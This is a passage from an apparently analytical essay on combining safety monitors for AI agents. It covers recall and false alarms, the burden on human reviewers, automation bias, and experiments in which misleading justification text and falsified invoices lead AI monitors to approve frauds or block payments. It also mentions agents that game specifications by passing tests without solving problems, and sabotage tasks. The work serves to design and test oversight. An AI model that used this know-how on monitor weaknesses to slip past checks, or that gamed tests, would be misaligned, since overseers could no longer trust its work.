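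This is a good reason to test what happens when the strongest layer fails, but a weaker guide to spending. Azaiez and Bier assume that attacks on different components succeed or fail independently, and that the defender can make an attack more expensive but not less likely to succeed. They acknowledge that a computer attack may cost the attacker almost nothing, in which case it would be more plausible to model defences as reducing the chance of success.

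Attackers can also learn during an attack. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, give an example in which the attacker can take a slow, certain route or break through a gateway that leads to 20 quick routes, each unlikely to succeed. In a model that assumes the attacker must break through the gateway again for each quick route, the slow route scores best, at 0.082 on a scale that rewards fast success. An attacker who breaks through once and then tries the quick routes in turn scores 0.177. A defender relying on the simpler model would underestimate the threat by more than half.

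Brown and Cox show that planning for the most likely attack can leave a defender worse off than hedging. In their example, an attack on target A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on target B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on either target would kill a million people if the target were undefended. Concentrating the budget on B would cut deaths from a successful attack on B to 100,000, while splitting it would cut deaths from a successful attack on either target to 200,000. If the attacker picks the target with the better odds, the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, and switches to A when it wouldn't, splitting the budget saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence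 with the best result under the least favourable probabilities.

Researchers have defeated layered AI defences as a whole in practice, and some sets of monitors fail together in experiments.

### Objections to reporting the minimum

Minimum recall can be too pessimistic. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) calls it a "common but conservative assumption" that an attacker sees every defence and picks the most damaging target, since real attackers often lack the information. Many bad cases may also be accidents, and there is no reason to expect accidents to cluster where the monitors are weakest. An adversary may also be incapable of the kind of sabotage that the monitors miss.

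Low recall may also be enough to catch someone who has to act repeatedly, provided each act of sabotage has an independent chance of raising a flag. If that chance is 18%, the chance of getting through ten acts without a flag is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. Independence is doubtful here, though. If the system always flags nine of the 50 forms of sabotage and never flags the other 41, an adversary who has found one of the 41 can repeat it indefinitely without being flagged.

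The minimum also depends on how finely the developer divides the cases. If every case counts as its own kind, any system that misses a case has a minimum of zero. Merging categories can raise the minimum. If the developer in the example combined sabotage with data leaks, the lowest figure with both layers working would rise from 18% to 63%, although the system would catch the same cases.

Small samples lower the minimum measured recall even when true recall is the same for every kind. If a system had 90% recall on each of 20 kinds, and the developer tested 50 cases of each, the lowest of the 20 results would average between 81% and 82%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) attributes a similar shortfall partly to this effect. In that paper, a statistical guarantee designed to hold 90% of the time in each of four groups held only 86 to 88% of the time in the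 worst group. Dropping the small groups isn't a good solution because it removes them from the analysis, as *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) points out. In monitoring, those could be the cases an adversary would choose.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a compromise between the average and the minimum, which is the worst performance over all groups that make up at least a given share of the cases. In the running example, recall is 18% for the worst 5% of cases, 63% for the worst 20% and 91% for all of them. A developer can also start with the recall it requires and calculate how large a group must be to guarantee it. If it requires 80%, every group containing at least 39% of the bad cases meets the standard, but some smaller groups don't. The method prevents a single odd record from setting the result, but the result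 still depends on which features of a case the developer uses to form the groups.

The best answer to these objections is to publish both the average and the minimum, because they describe different threats. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) draws this distinction for network attacks. The worst route matters most when an attacker concentrates on a single route, while a total over all routes is more suitable when automation makes it easy to launch many attacks at once. The developer should also settle the kinds of case before testing, even if it has reasons to keep the names of the weakest ones confidential.

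Each recall figure needs a case count. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing conversations, gives recall and counts for each category of harm, with the same 5% limit on false alarms throughout. The system caught 70 of 93 harmful requests about self-harm, or 75.3%, compared with 78.6% across all categories. The 95% confidence interval for self-harm runs from about 66% to 83%, so the category may not be a weak spot. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, attaches a confidence interval to every result. For the nine sabotage cases caught out of 50, the interval is 10% to 31%. The developer would need to test roughly 230 sabotage cases to narrow it to about five points either side.

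## False alarms and their cost to human reviewers

Testing layers on bad cases measures their recall but not their false alarms, which come from harmless activity. In live traffic, harmless episodes vastly outnumber bad ones, and every layer of a parallel system adds false alarms as well as correct detections.

Suppose the filter and monitor from the running example examine 1,000,000 harmless episodes and 100 bad ones in a week. Their recall is the same as before, so the filter flags 30 of the bad episodes and the monitor flags 90, including 29 that the filter also flags. The filter also flags 5,000 harmless episodes and the monitor flags 1,000, including 200 that the filter also flags.

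| Cases that go to reviewers | Bad cases | False alarms | Total alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 30 | 5,000 | 5,030 | 0.6% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| Flagged by either (parallel) | 91 | 5,800 | 5,891 | 1.5% |
| Flagged by both (series) | 29 | 200 | 229 | 12.7% |

Running the filter in parallel with the monitor catches one more bad case a week but adds 4,800 false alarms. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the extra alerts take 400 hours a week, which is full-time work for ten people. A developer might accept that workload to catch one episode of serious sabotage, but probably not to catch a minor breach of a usage policy.

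One in 4,801 of the alerts that only the filter raises is a bad case, compared with about one in 100,000 of all the episodes that the monitor passes. The filter is therefore about 20 times better than picking from those episodes at random, but reviewers still get 4,800 false alarms for each bad case.

### Base rates and precision

Precision depends on how common bad cases are, as well as on the monitor. If a share *p* of all episodes is bad, and a system has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

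precision = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In the earlier version of the example, one episode in 100 was bad, and the parallel system had a precision of 48% with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one episode in 10,000 were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 91 bad cases among 10,091 alerts, a precision of 0.9%. Precision measured on a test set with many bad cases is therefore a poor guide to precision in live traffic.

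People often overlook how rare an event is when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

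Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson's hypothetical site produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, precision is 66% for a detector that catches every intrusion and 58% for one that catches 70% of them. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, reviewers get about 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such detectors is how well they suppress false alarms.

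In the running example, the monitor catches 90 bad episodes, so for half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag only 90 of the million harmless ones. That is a false-positive rate of 0.009%, about a tenth of its actual rate. Checking a rate this low takes a lot of harmless data, since a test on 10,000 harmless episodes would produce only about one false alarm.

Axelsson worried about how operators would respond to false alarms. Studies in power stations, paper mills and other plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, though nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. An adversary can exploit this loss of faith. Axelsson cites old advice from the security trade that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

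### Comparing systems at the same alert budget

The pair's 91% recall is slightly higher than the monitor's 90%, but reviewers have to check more than five times as many alerts to achieve it. Suppose they can check only 1,090 alerts a week. With the monitor alone, they see all 90 bad cases it flags. If they pick at random from the pair's 5,891 alerts, they check 18.5% of them and see about 17 bad cases. They could avoid this loss by reading the monitor's alerts first, but they would then have no time for the alerts that only the filter raised.

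If the developer has the capacity for 5,891 reviews, it could also use that capacity for a more sensitive monitor. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. To compare two systems fairly, a developer should tune them to produce the same number of alerts and count how many bad cases each one catches.

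Suppose that at a lower threshold the monitor would catch 97 bad cases and raise 10,000 false alarms. Axelsson describes a simple check that uses two such settings. The developer could keep every alert from the stricter setting and add a random 53% of the extra alerts from the looser one. This would give about 5,800 false alarms, the same as the monitor and filter together, but 90 + 0.53 × 7 = 93.7 catches instead of 91. Adding the filter is therefore worse than choosing some of the monitor's extra alerts at random. Axelsson doesn't recommend random selection in practice, but any new arrangement ought to beat it. A threshold between the two settings would normally do better still and wouldn't require the filter.

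Lowering the threshold barely helps if the monitor scores the missed cases no higher than ordinary harmless ones. Then 4,800 more false alarms would bring only about 0.05 more catches, and adding the filter to gain one more catch would be much more worthwhile. A new layer is most useful for cases that the existing monitor scores as harmless, like the sabotage that only the filter caught in the earlier breakdown. A developer choosing between a new layer and a lower threshold should check what kinds of additional cases each option would catch, as well as how many.

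### Filtering in series

Requiring both layers to flag a case cuts the monitor's false alarms from 1,000 to 200, but also cuts the number of bad cases caught from 90 to 29. This rule is too strict for the first stage of a series, because early stages should keep almost every bad case and remove only harmless cases that are easy to recognise.

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector this way. It examined small windows of an image at many positions and sizes, almost none of which contained a face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows, or about one in 148,000. The first stage checked only two features, each a simple comparison of brightness, with a threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set. It let through 40% of the windows without faces, and later stages examined the remaining windows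 more thoroughly. The full detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features, but it checked an average of only ten features per window.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with ten stages that each keep 99% of the targets and 30% of the non-targets reaching them:

targets kept = 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%

non-targets kept = 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0006%

In the running example, such a series would send reviewers about 90 of the 100 bad cases and only six of the million harmless ones, for a precision of 94%. Each stage only has to remove 70% of the harmless cases that reach it. Most harmless cases are removed early, so on average each is checked by only 1.4 stages.

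Small losses also compound across stages. If each stage kept 95% of the bad cases it received, ten stages would keep 60%. At 99% per stage, 38 stages would keep only 68%.

These rates are harder to maintain in later stages because the remaining harmless cases look more like bad ones. Viola and Jones trained each stage on examples that had passed all the earlier ones, and found that later stages raised more false alarms for a given recall.

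A developer who measures each layer's false-positive rate separately on ordinary traffic and multiplies the rates will therefore usually underestimate the number of false alarms. In the running example, the filter flags 0.5% of harmless episodes and the monitor flags 0.1%. If their false alarms were independent, both would flag only five of the million harmless episodes, and the series would have a precision of 29 ÷ 34 = 85%. They actually both flag 200, perhaps because both flag authorised security tests, so the precision is 29 ÷ 229 = 12.7%.

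Suppose the developer loosens the filter so that it keeps 99 of the 100 bad cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The monitor then examines about 300,000 episodes instead of a million and still catches at least 89 bad cases. The reviewers' workload depends on how much the two layers' false alarms overlap. If the false alarms are independent, reviewers get about 300 instead of 1,000. If the filter keeps every harmless episode that the monitor would wrongly flag, they still get 1,000.

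### Reviewers and rare cases

The calculations so far assume that reviewers uphold a fixed share of the true flags they examine. Experiments on visual search suggest that this share can fall when real targets are rare.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

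In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people overlook rare targets or just answer too fast. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among other objects in 1,400 images. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When the share of images containing a tool fell from half to 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% for participants without this option, but only from 4% to 10% for those with it, an increase that could be due to chance. The participants had apparently noticed many of the tools but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

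Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the problem would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas their participants took under three seconds per image. But in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a later review of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note that radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. They also report that when targets are rare, people can mostly still tell them apart from other objects but require more evidence before reporting one. Wandering attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) name it as the main cause.

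This could make an extra layer harmful even if reviewers have time to read every alert. With the monitor alone, 8.3% of alerts are bad cases, which is close to the 10% condition in the 2005 experiment. With both layers in parallel, the share is 1.5%, close to the 1% condition. If reviewers missed targets at the rates in that experiment, they would recognise 76 of the 90 bad cases flagged by the monitor alone (90 × 0.84), and 64 of the 91 flagged by the pair (91 × 0.70). People reading an agent's logs may have quite different miss rates from people searching images. But adding the filter raises the number of bad cases flagged only from 90 to 91, so even a small drop in the share reviewers recognise would cancel its benefit. If reviewers uphold 80% of true flags with the monitor alone, the pair does worse overall once they uphold less than 79.1% of its true flags.

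A series filter raises the share of bad cases among the alerts, but the increase is small unless the filter is selective. According to Wolfe, cited in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), if 0.4% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, automatically clearing half of the scans raises the share among the remaining scans only to 0.8%.

Some kinds of bad case will be rare even if bad cases overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in airport baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In monitoring, reviewers who mostly see unauthorised access could similarly become worse at recognising sabotage, which the automated layers also tend to miss.

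Feedback can make the problem worse or better. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when told after each answer whether it was right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that most cases were harmless. But in a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated how many targets people had missed made them more willing to report one. Short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback also improved later searches for rare ones.

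A developer could apply this by adding known bad cases to the queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed. The added cases take up part of the alert budget. Raising the share of bad cases in the pair's queue from 1.5% to 10% would require adding about 550 cases a week.

### Wrong advice from a monitor

An alert usually comes with a score, a label or an explanation, and people tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

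Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that these figures may not apply in clinical practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

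Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI system with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined images from 60 cases without AI, then the same images with it six weeks later. The system missed 14 of the cancers. The readers' median recall on these was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

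The AI system's false alarms did less harm. Of the harmless cases it wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 21% without its help and 39% with it. However, extra prompts took up time, with median reading time rising from 25 seconds for cases with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was a small pilot with an unusually high share of AI errors, so its percentages are uncertain.

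Experience may protect reviewers from false alarms better than from misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated brain scans, including some that an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it, while the most experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. Taib and colleagues also tested experienced readers, but those readers overlooked many more of the cancers that the AI system had missed.

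Advice of this kind can lead a reviewer who would otherwise have judged cases independently to miss the same ones as the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of bad cases and a person then examines all the activity. If the person catches 71% of the monitor's misses, both layers miss 10% × 0.29 = 2.9% of bad cases. If seeing the monitor's verdict lowers that 71% to 39%, both layers miss 6.1%. A developer that has people audit a sample of unflagged activity should therefore have them record their own verdict before they see the monitor's.

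### Independent second readers

Breast screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram, which provides unusually large datasets on what a second human layer adds. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. The two readers worked in parallel: neither could see the other's decision, and the programme called a woman back for tests if either reader thought it necessary.

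| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| Precision | 21.0% | 13.4% | 19.7% |

The second reader found 13% more cancers, with about 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer. That is far fewer than the 4,800 false alarms per catch in the monitoring example. The result also shows that a screening system can operate with about 20% precision, well below the 50% that Axelsson thought too low for intrusion alarms.

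Even so, the readers' misses overlapped heavily. The researchers knew of 866 cancers, including those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The first reader found 71% of them and missed 250. The second reader found only 82 of those 250, or 33%. Both readers came from the same team of 13 radiologists, so if their misses had been independent, the second would have found roughly 71% of those 250 too. The missed cancers were probably harder to see, and some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

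It is less clear how much it matters whether the second reader knows the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the screening of 1,119,191 women in England. At a woman's first screening, seeing the first reader's decision seemed to influence the second reader if the decision was to call her back, but not if it was to clear her. When the first reader wanted to call her back, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, the second wanted to call her back about 2.3% of the time either way.

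This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that readers overlooked cancers an AI system had missed. It also differs from an earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, in which recall was 83% when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could. The English comparison did not randomise whether the first decision was hidden, so differences between screening centres may have affected the result. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict takes little effort and makes agreement between reviewers better evidence that an alert is correct.

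Programmes can reduce false alarms by having a third person or a group settle disagreements. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026) reports on another set of English data, in which the first reader wanted to call back 9.6% of women at their first screening and the second reader 8.9%. After arbitration, the programme called back only 7.5%. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), a Dutch study, double reading with discussion of disagreements found 37 more cancers among 148 more referrals. That is three false alarms per extra cancer, about half as many as in the programme that called back every woman either reader flagged, although the two studies covered different periods.

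Software can sometimes replace the second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a review of screening research, includes a British trial that compared two readers with one reader assisted by software on the same 28,204 women. Recall was nearly equal, at 87.7% for the two readers and 87.2% for the assisted reader, but the assisted reader called back 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for the two readers.

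### Reviewers who see only a summary

Mammogram readers can look at the whole image even when an AI system draws their attention to the wrong part of it, but someone reviewing an AI agent's activity may see only a monitor's summary of a session that lasted hours. If the summary omits a harmful action, the reviewer has no evidence of it. If the monitor flags a session for something trivial and misses a serious act elsewhere in the log, the reviewer may correctly dismiss the trivial matter and close the case without learning of the serious act.

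A reviewer who reads only the monitor's summaries can recognise a bad case only if its summary contains the evidence. Suppose the monitor flags 90 bad cases but omits the decisive action from nine of the summaries. A reviewer who upholds 80% of the cases with adequate evidence will recognise about 65 from the summaries, compared with 72 from the full logs.

A second reviewer who reads the same summaries can't recover the nine cases. If the two reviewers' other misses were independent, together they would recognise 78 cases from the summaries and 86 from the full logs. Adding more reviewers could not raise the number recognised from the summaries above 81.

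Full logs take longer to read, so reviewers may have time to read them for only some alerts. If a log takes six times as long to read as a summary, using full logs for a random tenth of alerts would increase total reading time by half. The developer could compare the verdicts on those logs with verdicts on their summaries to estimate how many flagged bad cases its reviewers are missing because of the summaries.

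## Experiments on AI monitors used together

AI monitors that share an input or a weakness can miss the same bad cases. Several recent experiments measure how often this happens. Their results are easier to interpret alongside the error rates of monitors used alone.

### Single monitors

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They collected 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained misbehaviour, so a monitor couldn't score well just by reacting to the subject of the request.

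The test covers three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety and permission breaches include insecure code and help with harmful requests. In the sycophancy and bias cases, a model abandons a correct answer because of a hint in the prompt. Specification gaming means meeting a task's scoring criteria while defeating its purpose, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54). The table shows the results for four of the models when they answered only yes or no.

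| Monitor | Missed safety and permission breaches | Missed sycophancy and bias | Missed specification gaming | Missed overall | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 36% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 30% | 39% |

Even the lowest of these false-positive rates, 32%, would produce 320,000 false alarms in a week with a million harmless episodes. The rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower, because many of the test's harmless responses were to requests that contained a temptation to misbehave. The models were also fairly cheap, and stronger ones are now available.

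GPT-4o-mini did worst on the safety breaches, where DeepSeek-V3 did best. Yang and colleagues didn't test pairs of monitors, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the two models' misses were independent within each kind of misbehaviour, 3.8% of the bad cases would get past both. That is lower than the 4.7% found by multiplying their average miss rates, so their different weaknesses would help, as the theory of correlated misses predicts. However, if their false alarms were also independent within each kind, a parallel system would flag about 61% of the harmless responses.

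Changing the instructions mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. When Yang and colleagues required the monitors to quote evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. For Qwen3-14B, however, both rates fell.

The experiments also included small models trained specifically for monitoring. After training on examples of secure and insecure code, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model missed 0.3% of the insecure code, down from 15%, and its false-positive rate on such code fell from 40% to 3%. But it missed 90% of the specification gaming in code, up from 43%. A developer who tested it only on insecure code would not discover this. A model trained this way could be useful alongside a general monitor but a poor replacement for one.

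### Wrong answers that language models share

A developer might buy monitors from different companies to avoid shared misses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how different the companies' models are. They used published results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and for 349 models on another set of 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right, because accurate models agree on many answers by being correct.

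In the first set, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the gap may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others, which the measure doesn't account for.

Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, and in the first set accuracy mattered much more than company. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added two percentage points. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement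 was about 74%. Upgrading both monitors in a pair could therefore reduce each one's misses while making the remaining misses more alike.

This measure doesn't apply directly to monitors that answer yes or no. A bad case has only one wrong answer, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The developer needs to know how often both monitors miss the same bad case.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it shows how similar the rankings from different models can be.

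Shared errors also matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. A monitor could similarly overlook a mistake it would have made itself.

Variety still helps: in other experiments, mixed groups of monitors have outperformed groups made up of copies of one monitor.

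### Twelve monitors and three sources of evidence

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, directly measured which monitors fail together. In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors check the proposal before the payment is made. Every monitor reads the original request, the payment details and the agent's written justification. Each also reads one of three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal. Zanolini ran four small models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, on each source, giving twelve monitors in total.

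A monitor here can miss a fraud by approving it, or raise a false alarm by blocking a correct payment. Zanolini tested attacks meant to cause each error, using falsified records and misleading text.

After a pilot with 2,200 cases, Zanolini pre-registered a second run by recording its hypotheses and pass marks in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the criteria to suit the results. The second run used 6,560 new cases and produced 111,752 verdicts.

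In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, no two monitors that read different sources both wrongly approved the payment. Models from all four companies were vulnerable when their source was compromised. Across pairs of monitors, failing together on frauds had a rank correlation of 0.77 with sharing a source and −0.21 with sharing a model family.

Part of this result follows from the design, because a falsified invoice can mislead only the monitors that read it. The result for the justification is more informative because all twelve monitors read it. Misleading text there could have caused wrong approvals across every source, but it almost never worked. While Zanolini was developing the attacks, the most successful text got its target to approve only 8.3% of the frauds.

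Blocking correct payments was much easier. Zanolini tested 38 misleading texts aimed at one or two of the model families. All 38 led the Mistral model to refuse at least half of the correct payments, averaged over its three sources. Seventeen had this effect on the Alibaba model, nine on the Meta model and none on the Google model, the smallest of the four.

The justification was a shared weakness. When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the twelve monitors, refusals caused by the texts fell to within five percentage points of the normal error rate. Hiding it removes one way of misleading many of the models at once, but doesn't make them individually any harder to mislead.

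### Counting sources instead of votes

A falsified record misleads only the monitors that read it, so Zanolini proposed approving a payment only if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. The alternative rules count or weight the monitors' votes. To compare the rules at similar safety, Zanolini tuned each one on half of the attacks, aiming to approve no more than 1% of frauds, and measured its performance on the other half.

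| Condition for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from readers of at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote, based on each monitor's accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approval from any five of the twelve monitors | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Approval from a majority | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Approval from all twelve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

Requiring approval from all twelve is parallel wiring, since a single refusal blocks the payment. This rule stopped every fraud but also nearly every correct payment.

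Simple vote counting does badly because four monitors read each source, so one falsified record can produce four wrong approvals. A safe rule therefore has to require at least five approvals. But if misleading text causes eight monitors to refuse a correct payment, only four approvals remain and the payment is blocked. A rule that counted the sources behind the approvals would allow the payment if the four approving monitors had read at least two sources between them.

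The source rule blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the best voting rule, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 9.8 points. In four further comparisons, Zanolini left the attacks aimed at one model family out of the tuning data. The advantage fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and in three of the four it was below Zanolini's preset five-point threshold for a meaningful difference. The size of the advantage depends on which attacks the voting rule was tuned on.

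The source rule also offers little protection against chance errors. If a falsified record misleads the monitors that read it and one other monitor makes an ordinary mistake, the fraud goes through. A stricter rule, requiring at least two approvals from outside any single source, approved none of the frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The worst-case test

Those percentages are averages over many attacks. Zanolini also tested whether any rule for combining the twelve verdicts could stop every fraud without blocking any correct payment, whichever of the measured attacks was used. Such a rule can exist only if, whenever an attack makes monitors refuse a correct payment, the monitors still approving it have read more than one source.

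The twelve monitors failed this test. One misleading text caused ten of them to refuse at least half of the correct payments. The remaining two ran on different companies' models, but both read the invoice. A falsified invoice could lead these two to approve a fraud while the other ten correctly refused it. The system would then receive the same twelve verdicts for a correct payment and for a fraud, so no rule based on the verdicts could distinguish the fraud from the correct payment.

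The condition held under every attack tested in the pilot, but a single new text later broke it. Zanolini had specified in advance that this would count as a negative result for the twelve monitors, and reported it as one.

Zanolini had also planned a version with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment details with the vendor record. It is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so misleading text does not affect it, but a falsified vendor record does. Under the attack that broke the original group, the rule engine and the two invoice readers still approved the correct payments. These approvals came from two sources, so the enlarged group passed the test. With the source rule, it blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% under the best voting rule.

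The rule engine's main contribution comes when nearly all the language models fail, which its accuracy on ordinary cases would not have revealed.

One rule engine isn't enough against an attacker who can falsify the vendor record and mislead every language model on the same payment. Zanolini calculates that withstanding *b* falsified records in that situation takes 2*b* + 1 monitors that text can't influence, each reading an independent record. With one falsified record and three such monitors, two will still approve a correct payment, and only the one reading the falsified record will approve a fraudulent one.

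Zanolini acknowledges that three such programs could do this job without any language models. But a program that compares fields can't judge a contract clause or tell whether a code change does what it should, so those tasks still need language models or people.

### Frontier models as monitors

Zanolini then repeated 340 of the pilot's cases with larger models, but did not pre-register this part. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 each read the three sources in turn and gave 1,020 verdicts.

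Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from three different companies, gave the same verdict every time, and Argon differed from them only once. The first three were wrong only when the source they were reading had false details. On these cases, having a second of these models read the same source would not have caught any more frauds.

Spreading one model across the sources did help. In their individual verdicts, these four models approved about 10% of the frauds under attack. Rules that required approval from two of the three sources approved no frauds in the half of the attacks kept for testing, and blocked no correct payments. With Opus and Astra, requiring every monitor's approval blocked 31% of correct payments. Because misleading text hardly affected these models, suitable voting rules did as well as counting sources.

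DeepSeek-V3.2 was much easier to mislead. Text in the justification made it refuse 45% of the targeted correct payments. All three DeepSeek monitors shared this weakness, and even the best rule for combining them blocked 34.5% of correct payments in the test half.

The misleading texts in these cases had been developed against the small models, so Zanolini also tested attacks developed against Opus. In one round, none of Opus's 640 verdicts was wrong. In another, Opus approved no frauds in 320 verdicts but wrongly refused 11 of 320 correct payments, all in one set of 40.

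Those 11 refusals led Zanolini to find another difference between the models. When an invoice e-mail contained what looked like a trace of tampering, Opus refused 30% of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Opus and Astra had agreed on all 1,020 earlier verdicts, so the overlap between their verdicts also depends on which cases a developer tests.

Requiring approval from only two of three sources limits the effect of this kind of caution. Suppose a rule engine reads the vendor record, and two language models, one reading the invoice and the other the portal, each wrongly refuse 30% of correct payments. If their refusals are independent, at least one model approves 1 − 0.3² = 91% of correct payments, and the rule engine's approval provides the second. Requiring all three approvals would let through only 0.7² = 49%.

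### Monitors that see reasoning, actions or both

Zanolini's monitors checked payments against outside records. Monitors of coding agents and similar systems more often read the agent's own output, including its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before and between actions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared three monitors of the same activity. One received only the reasoning, another received only the actions and final answers, and the third received everything. All three used GPT-5 Thinking, so differences in their scores came from the information they received.

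In some tests, the monitor had to work out whether a hint had influenced the agent's answer, rather than detect misbehaviour. In others, the agent had a coding task it could not complete honestly, so passing the task's tests proved that it had cheated. The experiments also included sabotage tasks, some set in a copy of OpenAI's own code.

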